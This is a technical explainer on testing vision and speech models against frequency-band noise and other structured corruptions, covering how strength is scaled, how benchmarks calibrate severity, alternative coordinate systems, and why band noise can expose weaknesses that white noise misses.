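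The width of the bands matters too. A typical photograph has about equal energy in every octave, so noise of equal norm in octave-wide bands also gives about equal ratios of image energy to noise energy. The two rules differ for bands of equal width in cycles. With noise of equal norm, the ratio in a ring from 100.8 to 112 cycles would be about 6.6 times lower than in a ring from 11.2 to 22.4 cycles. If the tester cuts white noise into octaves without rescaling it, the ratio falls by a factor of four from each octave to the next higher one.

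A tester who chooses the ratio rule must also decide whether to scale the noise to each image's own energy in the band or to the average over all images. A photograph of clear sky, for example, has almost no high-frequency energy. Scaling to that image's own energy adds almost no high-frequency noise, while scaling to the average adds enough to hide what little detail the photograph has.

### Limits on single pixels

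Researchers studying adversarial perturbations often limit the largest change to any pixel instead of the norm. This is useful when clipping is a concern or when results need to be comparable with those from attacks, but it allows some kinds of noise much more energy than others. A sinusoid peaks at about 1.4 times its root-mean-square (RMS) value. In white noise on a 32×32 channel, the largest of the 1,024 values is usually around 3.4 times the RMS value. At the same largest change, the sinusoid therefore has about 2.4 times the norm of the white noise and nearly six times the energy.

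Band noise lies in between. With only the lowest 3×3 square of coefficients, no pixel can exceed three times the typical value. The norm is steadier than the largest change, which depends on a single pixel in each draw and, in white noise, grows with the size of the image.

### Equal visibility

People see some frequencies better than others. Their contrast sensitivity (1 divided by the lowest contrast they can detect) peaks at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle in the human data that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use for comparison. To apply the equal-visibility rule, the tester measures the weakest noise people can detect in each band, then sets the noise in every band to the same multiple of that band's threshold.

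The result holds only for one viewing distance. The patterns of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues represent 4 degrees of the visual field, so the peak lies at 16 to 24 cycles per image. If the viewer moves closer until the image fills 8 degrees, the peak moves to 32 to 48 cycles per image. A model has no viewing distance, so the tester has to pick one for it. Noise is also harder to notice in a busy photograph than on a plain grey screen, so thresholds from plain screens do not apply directly to photographs.

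An alternative is to use a formula that estimates how degraded an image looks. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, define visual change as

$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF})$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the visual information in the original image survives. The score based on it, $\Delta_v$, is 0 for an undamaged image and 1 when nothing recognisable remains. It is computed separately for each image because the same setting can have opposite effects on different images. For example, extra brightness hides objects in a bright picture but reveals them in a dark one.

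Their data show that images with equal $\Delta_v$ are not always equally hard for people to classify. They tested 7,718 people on 14 corruption types, showing each image for 200 milliseconds and asking for one of 16 categories. Human accuracy followed nearly the same curve for four kinds of noise, and another shared curve for five kinds of blur. For the remaining types, accuracy began to fall at different values of $\Delta_v$ and with different slopes. The scale therefore works reasonably well within a group of similar corruptions. Only an experiment with people could show whether band noise at different frequencies forms such a group.

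### Why one strength is not enough

Under any of the rules, testing at a single strength can mislead, because the differences between bands disappear if the noise is too weak to lower accuracy much or so strong that accuracy reaches its floor in every band. That floor can be well above zero, since a model may guess correctly or answer a question from its wording alone.

At intermediate noise strengths, the accuracy curves of two models can cross. Shen and colleagues compared two sizes of the same vision transformer, DeiT, under uniform noise. The larger model was more accurate while $\Delta_v$ stayed below 0.8. Beyond that, its accuracy fell quickly to well below the smaller model's, so the models' ranking would differ between a test at 0.5 and one at 0.9.

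A better test measures accuracy at several strengths in each band, for example at norms of 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and plots the whole curve. The choice of rule then matters less, because if all the images have similar energy in the band, a reader can convert the horizontal axis from norm to signal-to-noise ratio without running the model again. In the imaginary example, a reader needs the full table to see both findings, because the row for norm 2 shows only one of them.

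Any summary of the curve still depends on the unit chosen for strength, whether it is a threshold (the strength at which accuracy falls to, say, 50%) or an average. An average also depends on the range and spacing of the strengths. Shen and colleagues average accuracy uniformly over $\Delta_v$ from 0 to 1, so images with a $\Delta_v$ above 0.8 get a fifth of the weight in the score.

### How benchmarks set severity

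The same problem is usually harder in benchmarks with many kinds of corruption, because types such as fog and blur have no common unit. For the five levels of ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich chose preset parameter settings. They wanted each type to range from "negligible to pulverizing", and did not make the types equally difficult. AlexNet, an early image classifier that they used as a baseline, got 43.5% of clean images wrong. Its average error over the five levels was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so the same levels reduced its accuracy by an average of 13 points for one type and 49 for the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich corrected for this afterwards by dividing each model's error by AlexNet's.

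Five settings can also leave gaps in the range of $\Delta_v$. Shen and colleagues divided this range into 40 equal steps and counted a step as covered if at least 20 images fell into it. For the nine ImageNet-C types they examined, coverage ran from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. For Gaussian noise, almost no images had a $\Delta_v$ below 0.5. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet-C accuracy on Gaussian noise had different results when the test covered the full range, and another pair swapped ranks.

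Some newer benchmarks tie severity to a measurement. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) test systems that look for missing people in drone images. For eight of nine corruption types, they check on 20 images that a chosen statistic, such as contrast or mean brightness, moves steadily in the right direction as severity rises. They warn against using the statistic to compare types. In their results, smoke and dust at the highest severity leave images with almost identical contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489, measured as the spread of brightness values), but on one dataset the detector YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. Their dust differs from their smoke in colour, in the spatial frequency of the haze and in its coarse grain, and overall contrast measures none of these. Matching the norm of band noise has the same weakness, because noise with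 the same norm can differ in every other way.

### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 49 corruption types. Of these, 42 come in low, middle and high severity and 7 are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The main results are averages over nine models on samples from the question sets MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning.

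*VLM-RobustBench* concludes that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. On MMBench, low-severity glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, while high-severity darkening, to a tenth of the image's brightness, lowered them by only 1.6. A separate table gives an average drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models under the same darkening. That is hard to reconcile with 1.6 for all nine models, but even 4.0 is about half the loss from mild glass blur. The largest drop, 33.9 points, came from enlarging the image at high severity. A later version of the paper extends the test to 15 models and reaches the same conclusion.

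Saxena and colleagues also checked whether more severity did more damage within each type:

| Measure | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases where the drop shrank at some step up in severity | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| Average rank correlation between severity and drop | 0.71 | 0.34 |

If severity had no effect on the order of three different drops, five of the six possible orders, or 83%, would count as violations. The observed rates are lower, so severity does carry information, though less on MMMU-Pro. Many violations are probably small. At low severity, about 80% of the MMBench drops were no more than one point, and one question in a sample of 869 is worth 0.12 points. Fixed random seeds make a result repeatable, but they don't rule out sampling variation, as Saxena and colleagues claim, because a different sample of questions could still reverse a difference of one or two answers.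 MMMU-Pro is especially prone to such reversals because removing the image entirely lowers the score by only 11.9 points there, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

Glass blur is a clearer exception. As severity increased, the average drop on MMBench went from 7.0 points to 5.6 and then 4.1 for the Qwen models, and from 9.8 to 8.3 and then 7.1 for the InternVL models. Glass blur moves pixels around at random and also smooths the image, and the only setting listed as changing with severity is the amount of smoothing. The drop may shrink because heavier smoothing removes some of the speckle that the moved pixels create, so the image looks worse to people but contains less high-frequency noise.

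The comparison between types is weaker evidence than it seems, because Saxena and colleagues ordered the levels by appearance only within each type. Their procedure does not make "low" glass blur comparable with "high" darkening. The results therefore show that severity labels do not transfer between types, but not what would happen with images that people judged equally degraded. Levels within a type are also not always out of order. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, all 23 corruption types did more damage on average at each higher level, though the damage grew at different rates. Distant defocus, for example, worsened performance by 18% at the light level and 182% at the high one.

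### Calibration by bisection

A tester can search for the setting that produces a chosen amount of damage instead of using preset levels. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) do this for satellite and aerial images in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*. They corrupt the training labels, which are maps of which pixels are water, forest or burned land, rather than the images themselves. Their four types of error, each with one adjustable setting, shift the map, make it coarser, loosen its outlines or leave objects out.

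They measure label quality by the overlap between the corrupted map and the clean one, averaged over classes, where 1 means a perfect match. A bisection search then adjusts each setting until the overlap is within 0.01 of a target, either 0.85 or 0.70. Bisection starts with one setting that is too weak and another that is too strong, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that must contain the target and repeats. For band noise, with a target accuracy on a reference model, the search is:

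```
lo, hi = 0, 16        # accuracy is above target at lo, below it at hi
repeat 10 times:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2
    if accuracy(reference, band, norm=mid) > target:
        lo = mid      # noise too weak
    else:
        hi = mid      # noise too strong
```

Ten tests narrow a range of 16 to less than 0.02. For the high band of the imaginary model and a target of 50%, the search would try norms of 8, 4, 2 and 3 and settle just below 3. Every step should use the same images and noise patterns, with only the scale changed, so that chance differences between draws don't affect the search. With 1,000 test images, accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so matching the target more closely than that has little value.

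The method requires damage to grow steadily with the setting, and the glass blur results show that it does not always do so. The method is useful for targets with no simple formula, such as accuracy, $\Delta_v$ or the energy that remains after clipping. It is unnecessary for norms and energy ratios, which the tester can set directly by scaling the noise.

Calibration can change how harmful a type of label error appears. At equal label quality, shifted maps did the least harm on all nine datasets that Saif and colleagues compared, whereas an earlier study with fixed settings ranked shifts as the most harmful type. Calibration may not explain the whole reversal, because the earlier study trained its networks from scratch and Saif and colleagues mostly used pretrained ones. Calibration also doesn't hold perfectly from one random draw to the next. Saif and colleagues tuned each setting on the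 first of eight draws, and on one dataset the other draws of missing objects were milder than intended, so they rescaled the affected results.

### What a reference model hides

The target used by Saif and colleagues is a property of the labels, so it favours no model. Matching the damage to a reference model instead hides how that model's own robustness differs between bands. Suppose the tester uses the imaginary model as the reference and adjusts the noise until it scores 50% in both bands, which takes a norm of about 3 in the high band and about 9 in the low band. The reference then necessarily looks equally robust in both. A second model that tolerates the same norm in each band would look fragile at low frequencies, but only because the test noise is stronger there to match the reference's unusually high tolerance.

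In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built ten corruption types that differ from those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had about the same average error on them as on ImageNet-C. They then tested ResNet-50s trained on various kinds of altered images. The table gives some of the average errors.

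| Training | ImageNet-C | New types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (the reference) | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (varied changes to colour and geometry) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted in other styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |

The two benchmarks are equally hard for the reference, but Patch Gaussian goes from the best of the three special methods to the worst. All seven special methods that Mintun and colleagues tested did worse on the new corruption types, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. They attribute this to training images that are more similar to ImageNet-C's corruptions than to the new ones. Five other networks that don't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent change, so matching to a reference can work tolerably well for models that resemble it in the relevant way.

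The match also held only on average. The reference model's error on individual new types ranged from 32.4% to 84.7%, and was 79.0% on single-frequency noise, which is closely related to Fourier basis noise. Anyone who calibrates band noise to a model should match each band separately and publish the resulting norms, so that others can undo the calibration once the reference model is outdated.

### When people can no longer identify the image

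Whatever rule sets the noise strength, the original label stops being a fair standard once the noise is too strong. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, human accuracy fell slowly until $\Delta_v$ reached about 0.8 and then quickly. Above 0.85, the three best models were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise. At such strengths, the label still correctly names what was photographed, and a model that recognizes it has done something useful, but a model that misses it has not failed at anything people can do. *SwordBench* omits the highest ImageNet-C severity for this reason.

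The limit depends on the task. People can tell a dog from a boat under more noise than they can tell two dog breeds apart, so a limit measured with 16 categories is too high for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. People may also do better if they can look at the image for longer than 200 milliseconds. Since the limit can differ between bands, a tester needs human data for each band and should mark the limit on each accuracy curve.

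A corruption can also change the correct answer while the picture stays clear. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, and inverting its colours changes the answer to a question about colour. *VLM-RobustBench* keeps the expected answers fixed, and mirroring lowered MMBench scores by 6.9 points and inversion by 10.1. Some of that drop may come from answers that were correct for the altered picture but marked wrong.

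Drops in performance beyond the human limit can still matter in practice. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated a dim dusk exposure, with about 1/22 of the original light, all three of their detectors found nobody. A rescue team needs to know about this failure, even if a person would also find nobody in the same frame.

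## What other parts of an input can a corruption target?

Band noise is one case of a general recipe. Take any description of the input that converts back into the input, choose some of its coordinates, disturb only those, and convert back:

$$x'=T^{-1}\big(D_B(Tx)\big)$$

Here $T$ converts the input $x$ into new coordinates, $B$ is the chosen set of coordinates, and $D_B$ changes only those coordinates. For band noise, $T$ is the Fourier transform and $D_B$ adds random values inside the mask.

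If $T$ is linear, adding noise to the new coordinates is equivalent to adding a pattern to the pixels. *T-MLA* (2025), on attacks against image compression systems, makes this point about wavelets. Gaussian white noise remains Gaussian white noise under any rotation of the coordinates, so using rotated coordinates makes no difference unless the tester targets only some of them.

Results are easiest to interpret when the coordinates are orthonormal, meaning that the patterns they represent are at right angles to each other and each have a norm of 1. Noise in some coordinates then leaves the others unchanged and has the same energy in pixels, as with Fourier waves. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves a related result about the gradient, which lists how fast a model's error changes with each pixel. Applying $T$ to the gradient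 gives the model's sensitivity to each new coordinate if and only if $T$ is unitary, the general term for a change between orthonormal coordinates. The Fourier, cosine and orthogonal wavelet transforms are all unitary when suitably scaled.

The tester also needs to know how much energy the corruption added, and at which frequencies. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, describes a bug in its own code. Software can put frequency zero in either of two places, and the code was written for the wrong one, so LowBandNoise added high-frequency noise and HighBandNoise added low-frequency noise. The findings still held because the analysis was based on each corruption's measured spectrum rather than its name.

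Finally, the corruption must leave the correct label unchanged, and whether it does depends on the task as well as the coordinates. Colour noise does not change the label when the task is to tell buses from boats, but it can when the task is to judge whether a tomato is ripe.

### Adding noise, filtering and scrambling phase

$D_B$ can corrupt a band without adding anything. The table shows three ways to disturb the two-cycle band of the eight-pixel row with two bright dots.

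| Operation | First four pixels | Peak of the two-cycle wave | Energy of the row | Norm of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Add noise (a wave with a peak of 0.2, a quarter of a cycle out of step) | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Filter the band out | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| Shift the band's phase by a quarter of a cycle | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.20 | 2.24 | 0.57 |

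After adding noise, the original wave is still part of the sum, but the model cannot separate it from the noise. Averaging many copies, each with independent noise, would recover the wave. Filtering permanently removes the wave, leaving only four faint dots, so averaging cannot recover it.

Phase scrambling preserves the amount of contrast at each frequency but destroys its spatial arrangement. In this example, it turns two bright dots on a darker background into two dark dots on a lighter one, with exactly the same energy. A model that used only the amount of contrast at each frequency would give the same output for both images. Scrambling every phase in a photograph leaves a cloudy texture with no recognisable objects.

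Only noise lets the tester set the strength independently of the image. Filtering amounts to adding the exact negative of the image's own band, so the norm of the change is the norm of that band. With phase scrambling, a shift by an angle $\theta$ changes a coefficient of amplitude $A$ by

$$|Ae^{i\theta}-A|^2=2A^2(1-\cos\theta)$$

which averages $2A^2$ over random angles. The change therefore has, on average, twice the energy of the band. Since photographs have most of their energy per coefficient at low frequencies, filtering or scrambling a low band changes the picture far more than doing the same to a high band of equal width in cycles.

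Both operations have weaker versions. A filter can halve a band instead of deleting it, and a soft mask can scramble phases partially. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, use a soft mask to alter training images:

$$\phi'=\angle\big(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the original phase, $\phi_r$ is the random phase, and $\angle$ denotes the angle of a complex number. $M=1$ keeps the original phase and $M=0$ replaces it with the random one. At $M=0.75$ the phase is within about 19 degrees of the original, and at $M=0.25$ it is within about 19 degrees of the random phase, so the change from original to random phase is sharper than the mask's change from 1 to 0.

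Taking the random phases from the Fourier transform of a white-noise image keeps the mirrored coefficients consistent. Clipping out-of-range pixels afterwards (Shao and colleagues clip softly) means the amplitudes no longer exactly match the originals.

Anyone reusing the masks should check their units. Shao and colleagues centre one mask at 4.5 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. If the scale is in cycles per image, the centre is at 22.6 cycles, below the band of 28 to 56 cycles that they wanted to keep. They presumably meant 4.5 octaves above 1.75 cycles, which puts the centre at 39.6 cycles, the middle of the band.

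### Cosine-transform diagonals

The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of products of cosines:

$$C[u,v]=a_u a_v\sum_{m,n}x[m,n]\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)u}{2M}\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)v}{2N}$$

The constants $a_u$ and $a_v$ give each pattern a norm of 1. The indices count half-cycles, so $u=3$ means one and a half cycles across the image. All coefficients are real, and they don't come in mirrored pairs that must be kept consistent.

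In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) group the coefficients by diagonal, so that all coefficients in a group have the same $u+v$. They transform the whole image as one block, set the coefficients on chosen diagonals to zero in all three colour channels, and transform back. A 224×224 image has 447 diagonals, a compromise between a few broad bands and 50,176 separate coefficients. Adding random values to the chosen diagonals instead of setting them to zero produces noise.

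The lowest diagonals of cosine coefficients isolate gradual shading, such as a picture that is bright on the left and dark on the right, better than a Fourier band does. The Fourier transform treats the image as a repeating tile, so the dark right edge of one copy meets the bright left edge of the next in a sharp jump. The cosine transform avoids this jump by treating the image as mirrored at its edges. For a straight ramp of eight pixels, the lowest cosine coefficient above the mean holds 99% of the energy of the variation, while the lowest Fourier pair holds 65%. Şirin and colleagues attribute the low-frequency content of their images, which include tissue slides and textiles, to background features such as shading and camera effects.

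The disadvantage is that diagonals specify frequency and direction less precisely. The diagonal with $u+v=10$ contains vertical stripes with 5 cycles per image and a pattern at (5, 5) with about 3.5 cycles. A product of two cosines is also a sum of two waves that lean opposite ways, so no cosine coefficient can isolate stripes that lean left.

### Wavelets, and the limit on precision

A Fourier band covers the whole picture. Wavelets describe an image by scale and location together, so a tester can add fine-grained noise to one corner. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels $a$ and $b$ with

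$$s=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad d=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

In the eight-pixel row, the differences $d$ are 0.28, 0, 0.28 and 0, one for each pair. Setting the first difference to zero gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4. This change smears the first dot and leaves the second unchanged, whereas a filter on the two-cycle band changes both. Repeating the procedure on the sums $s$ gives successively coarser scales.

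For an image, the tester applies the step along the rows and then along the columns. *Trans-defense* (2025), a study of ways to clean up attacked images, explains that each level produces a coarse version of the image and three sets of details that differ in direction. On a 224×224 channel, the second level of details nominally covers 28 to 56 cycles per image, and each coefficient affects a 4×4-pixel square. To put noise from that octave into the top left quarter of the image, the tester disturbs the 2,352 second-level detail coefficients there.

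Haar wavelets separate frequencies poorly. Along a row, about 18% of the energy of noise in the finest differences lies below the octave they are supposed to cover. Longer wavelets, such as the smoother Daubechies wavelets, leak less energy into other octaves, but each of their coefficients affects more pixels.

No choice of wavelet avoids this trade-off. If $\sigma_x$ is the spread of a pattern's energy in position along one axis, and $\sigma_f$ is the spread in frequency around its centre, both measured as standard deviations, then

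$$\sigma_x\,\sigma_f\ge\frac{1}{4\pi}$$

On a 224-pixel axis, a patch of waves with a spread of 10 pixels has a frequency spread of at least 1.8 cycles per image, and one with a spread of 2 pixels has a frequency spread of at least 8.9. A narrow band around 40 cycles per image can therefore fit into a fairly small patch, but noise confined to about 2 to 4 cycles per image has to cover much of the picture. The extremes are a single sinusoid, which has an exact frequency and no location, and a single changed pixel, which has an exact location and contains every frequency.

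Applying the cosine transform to separate blocks of an image, as JPEG does, is a compromise. In a block of 8 pixels, the slowest pattern other than a constant has half a cycle, or 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Anything slower gets mixed up with the average brightness of the blocks. This fits Şirin and colleagues' finding that large blocks were better than small ones at capturing the low-frequency cues their models had learned.

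### Brightness and colour

Noise added to the red, green and blue channels usually changes both brightness and colour. The coordinates used in the JPEG format separate the two. They are brightness $Y$ (the same weighted sum of red, green and blue as before) and two colour differences, $C_b$ (roughly, how blue a pixel is) and $C_r$ (roughly, how red). Raising $C_b$ by 0.1 adds 0.177 to blue and takes 0.034 from green, while raising $C_r$ by 0.1 adds 0.140 to red and takes 0.071 from green. Both changes leave $Y$ the same. Band noise added only to $C_b$ and $C_r$ therefore makes coloured blotches or grain without changing brightness, which no choice of frequencies in the original channels can do.

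These coordinates are not orthonormal. Equal steps in $C_b$ and $C_r$ have norms of about 0.18 and 0.16 in red, green and blue, so noise in $C_b$ has about a third more energy. The tester should convert the noise back to red, green and blue and rescale it there to meet the energy budget. Clipping also reintroduces changes in brightness wherever a colour is already near its limit. JPEG is a poor format for these images because it usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which erases the finest colour noise.

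### Principal components

The representations so far are the same for every dataset. Principal components come from the data. The tester subtracts the average image from a large set of training images, computes how every pair of pixel values varies together, and takes the eigenvectors of that covariance matrix. These are orthonormal patterns $u_1,u_2,\dots$, ordered by how much the images differ along each one. The corrupted image is

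$$x'=x+\sum_{j\in B}\varepsilon_j u_j$$

with random $\varepsilon_j$. If each $\varepsilon_j$ has the same variance, every chosen component gets the same energy. If the variance is proportional to that of the data, the noise resembles the ordinary differences between images.

Suppose a dataset contains only copies of the eight-pixel row with two dots, and the dots brighten or dim together from copy to copy. Its only principal component is then $(1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Noise along this component changes only the dots. Noise restricted to a Fourier band can't do this, because the pattern's energy is spread over the constant, the two-cycle wave and the four-cycle wave.

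Adding noise along the principal components of the training images differs most from an ordinary frequency test when objects always appear in the same place, as in passport photographs or chest X-rays. In a varied collection of photographs, with objects in any position, the leading components look much like sinusoids, so the two tests become nearly the same. Noise in the last components, along which the training images hardly differ, tests how a model handles variation it has never seen. Noise in the leading components is riskier because a strong change along one may turn an image into a plausible example of another class.

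The covariance matrix becomes impractically large for larger images. It is manageable for CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, but a 224×224 colour image has 150,528, and the matrix would have nearly 23 billion entries. One can compute only the first few principal components, or work with small patches.

### Time and frequency in speech

A Fourier transform of a whole recording shows which frequencies it contains but not when they occur. Audio researchers therefore use the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and transforms each one. This produces a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency. A tester can target a frequency band, a moment, or a band at one moment in this grid.

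For sound, the trade-off is between precision in frequency and precision in time. *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* (Trinh and Mandel, 2020) uses windows of 64 milliseconds, which give frequencies 15.6 Hz apart. Halving the window would locate sounds more precisely in time but double the spacing between frequencies. The windows start every 16 milliseconds, so each instant falls into four of them and the spectrogram's coordinates are not orthogonal. If a tester changes one point of the spectrogram, converts it back to sound and recomputes the spectrogram, the neighbouring points will have changed too.

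The same three operations are available for audio, and studies often use filtering. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) removes one band at a time from a whole recording and measures how much less probable each word (or part of a word) in a language model's answer becomes. It sets increases to zero, so a band that misleads the model gets the same score as one that the model ignores. *MRMAD* (2026), a test of whether audio models notice degraded sound, keeps only the frequencies from $f_c(1-r/2)$ to $f_c(1+r/2)$, where $f_c$ is the centre. It makes the corruption more severe by reducing $r$ while $f_c$ stays fixed. With a centre of 1,000 Hz, for example, $r=1.6$ keeps 200 to 1,800 Hz and $r=0.4$ keeps 800 to 1,200 Hz. Moving the centre as well would make it hard to separate the effect of severity from that of frequency.

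Fan and Williamson (2024), in *From the perspective of perceptual speech quality*, split speech and background noise from cafés, buses and streets into 32 frequency bands, each about as wide as one of the ear's filters. In their main experiment, they mixed 16 neighbouring bands at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10, 0 or 10 decibels (dB; every 10 dB is a factor of 10 in energy) and the other bands at 0 dB. People who rated the sound quality were least tolerant of noise in the middle frequencies. However, they set the ratio for the 16 target bands as a group but for each of the other bands separately, so some bands within the group can be much noisier than others.

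"Bubble noise" targets time and frequency together. In *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines*, Trinh and Mandel cover a sentence with noise 24 dB stronger than the speech, then open randomly placed oval holes in which the noise is up to 80 dB weaker. At their widest points, the holes last 350 milliseconds and span seven ear-filter widths in frequency. These were the smallest dimensions that caused no audible artefacts. They are far above the mathematical minimum, probably because even slight leakage from the surrounding noise fills such a deep hole.

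In a 2020 experiment, Trinh and Mandel took 100 sentences from recorded meetings, all of which a Kaldi-based speech recogniser transcribed perfectly, and made 1,000 noisy versions of each. For every word, they marked the spectrogram points whose audibility correlated with correct recognition, then covered everything else with noise. With 89% of the speech energy covered, the recogniser got 29% of the target words right, compared with 22% when they left the loudest parts of the word uncovered instead. This modest advantage shows that loudness alone doesn't determine which parts of the speech signal a recogniser needs.

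How much a band matters can also depend on the noise in the rest of the recording. *Thoughts on the potential to compensate a hearing loss in noise* (2021) measured a speech recogniser's threshold signal-to-noise ratio on sentences built from a 50-word vocabulary. Masking that mainly hid speech between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz raised the threshold by 2.3 dB in steady noise (1.7 times the speech energy) but by 15.0 dB in fluctuating noise (about 32 times). In steady noise, the recogniser could identify the sentences almost as well from the low frequencies alone.

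Filtering experiments on speech use the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken. It can exceed 100% if a model adds many words. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) includes low-pass and high-pass filters among its 114 test conditions and reports the increase in word error rate over clean speech. This increase is the counterpart of an accuracy drop.

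The increase can be abrupt. *CIS-BWE* (2025) tested DeepSpeech, an older speech recogniser, on recordings labelled 16, 8 and 4 kHz and found error rates of 2%, 6% and 90%. The labels appear to be sampling rates, and a recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. If so, removing everything above 4,000 Hz did little harm, but also removing the 2,000–4,000 Hz range made the recogniser almost useless.

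*Prosody-to-Text* (2026) suggests that such failures can occur even when the remaining frequencies hold usable information. It kept only the lowest frequencies of speech from two datasets, Yodas and AnimeVox. On this filtered speech, Whisper-Large, a widely used recogniser, had error rates of 100% and 113%. The smaller Whisper-Medium, after further training on filtered speech, had error rates of 36% and 60%. The low frequencies therefore carried a good deal of information about the words, which Whisper-Large had not learned to use. Given the correct text so far, the retrained model also predicted the next piece of text correctly 79% and 67% of the time, though some of that accuracy must come from guessing by context. A model given only the pitch and loudness of the voice made substantially more errors, so rhythm and melody alone may not explain the result. However, that model had a more complicated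 design and may have needed more training data.

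## Why does structured noise expose failures that random noise misses?

White noise spreads its energy over every direction in which an image can change, but a model usually reacts strongly to only some of them, so most of the energy has little effect. Band noise with the same norm concentrates its energy in fewer directions. It does much more damage than white noise if the model is sensitive to those directions, and less if it isn't.

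*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an extreme example of this effect. Each picture contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. No linear classifier can tell the classes apart by the direction of the line, but one that adds up the pixels classifies every picture correctly.

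This classifier uses only the zero-frequency coefficient. In a 50×50 picture with a brightness offset of 0.002 per pixel, darkening the whole picture by slightly more than 0.002 makes it misclassify every vertical line. That change has a norm of about 0.1, while white noise needs a norm of about 2.15 to change 1% of the answers. Noise restricted to other frequencies never changes an answer, however strong, as long as no pixel clips.

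### The dilution effect

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and picks a class by its sign. (With more classes, $w$ is the difference between the weights of two of them.) Noise $z$ changes the score by $w\cdot z$. If $z$ is white noise of norm $e$ in $d$ dimensions, each value has a variance of $e^2/d$ and the values are uncorrelated, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot z)=\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{e^2}{d}=\frac{e^2|w|^2}{d}$$

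Noise in a band of $m$ coefficients can vary in $m$ directions. (A mirrored pair counts as two coefficients, and its two directions are a sine and a cosine.) The same energy now goes into $m$ directions instead of $d$, and only the part of $w$ inside the band matters. Calling that part $Pw$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot z_B)=\frac{e^2|Pw|^2}{m}$$

Dividing the second variance by the first gives

$$\frac{d}{m}\cdot\frac{|Pw|^2}{|w|^2}$$

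which is the band's share of the squared weights divided by its share of the coefficients. Band noise is worse than white noise of equal norm whenever this ratio exceeds 1.

Suppose the input is one channel of a CIFAR-10 image, so $d=1{,}024$, and its score is 3 standard deviations from the boundary under white noise. Suppose also that the squared weights are divided among three bands as follows.

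| Noise | Coefficients | Share of squared weights | Variance relative to white noise | Margin in standard deviations | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 1,024 | 100% | 1 | 3 | 0.13% |
| Low band | 9 | 10% | 11.4 | 0.89 | 19% |
| Middle band | 515 | 85% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.1% |
| High band | 500 | 5% | 0.10 | 9.4 | practically 0 |

Noise in the low band causes about 140 times as many errors as white noise, although that band has only a tenth of the squared weights. Noise in the high band is almost harmless because the classifier hardly uses that band's coefficients, which make up half of the total.

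The error rates assume that the change in the score follows a normal distribution. This assumption is slightly inaccurate because there are only nine coefficients and the noise is rescaled to the same norm in every draw. The exact error rate for the low band is 20%.

### White noise as an average over bands

If the bands cover the whole spectrum without overlapping, their shares of the squared weights add up to 1. The white-noise variance is therefore an average of the band variances, weighted by the number of coefficients in each band:

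$$\frac{e^2|w|^2}{d}=\sum_B\frac{m_B}{d}\cdot\frac{e^2|P_Bw|^2}{m_B}$$

In a 32×32 image, the top octave gets 72% of the weight in this average and the nine lowest coefficients get 0.9%. The variance of those nine coefficients has to be very large before it affects the average much.

Suppose retraining doubles the classifier's weights in the low band but leaves its other weights and the image's score unchanged. The error rate rises from 19% to 33% under low-band noise, but only from 0.13% to 0.43% under white noise. A test on 1,000 images would probably not detect the increase under white noise.

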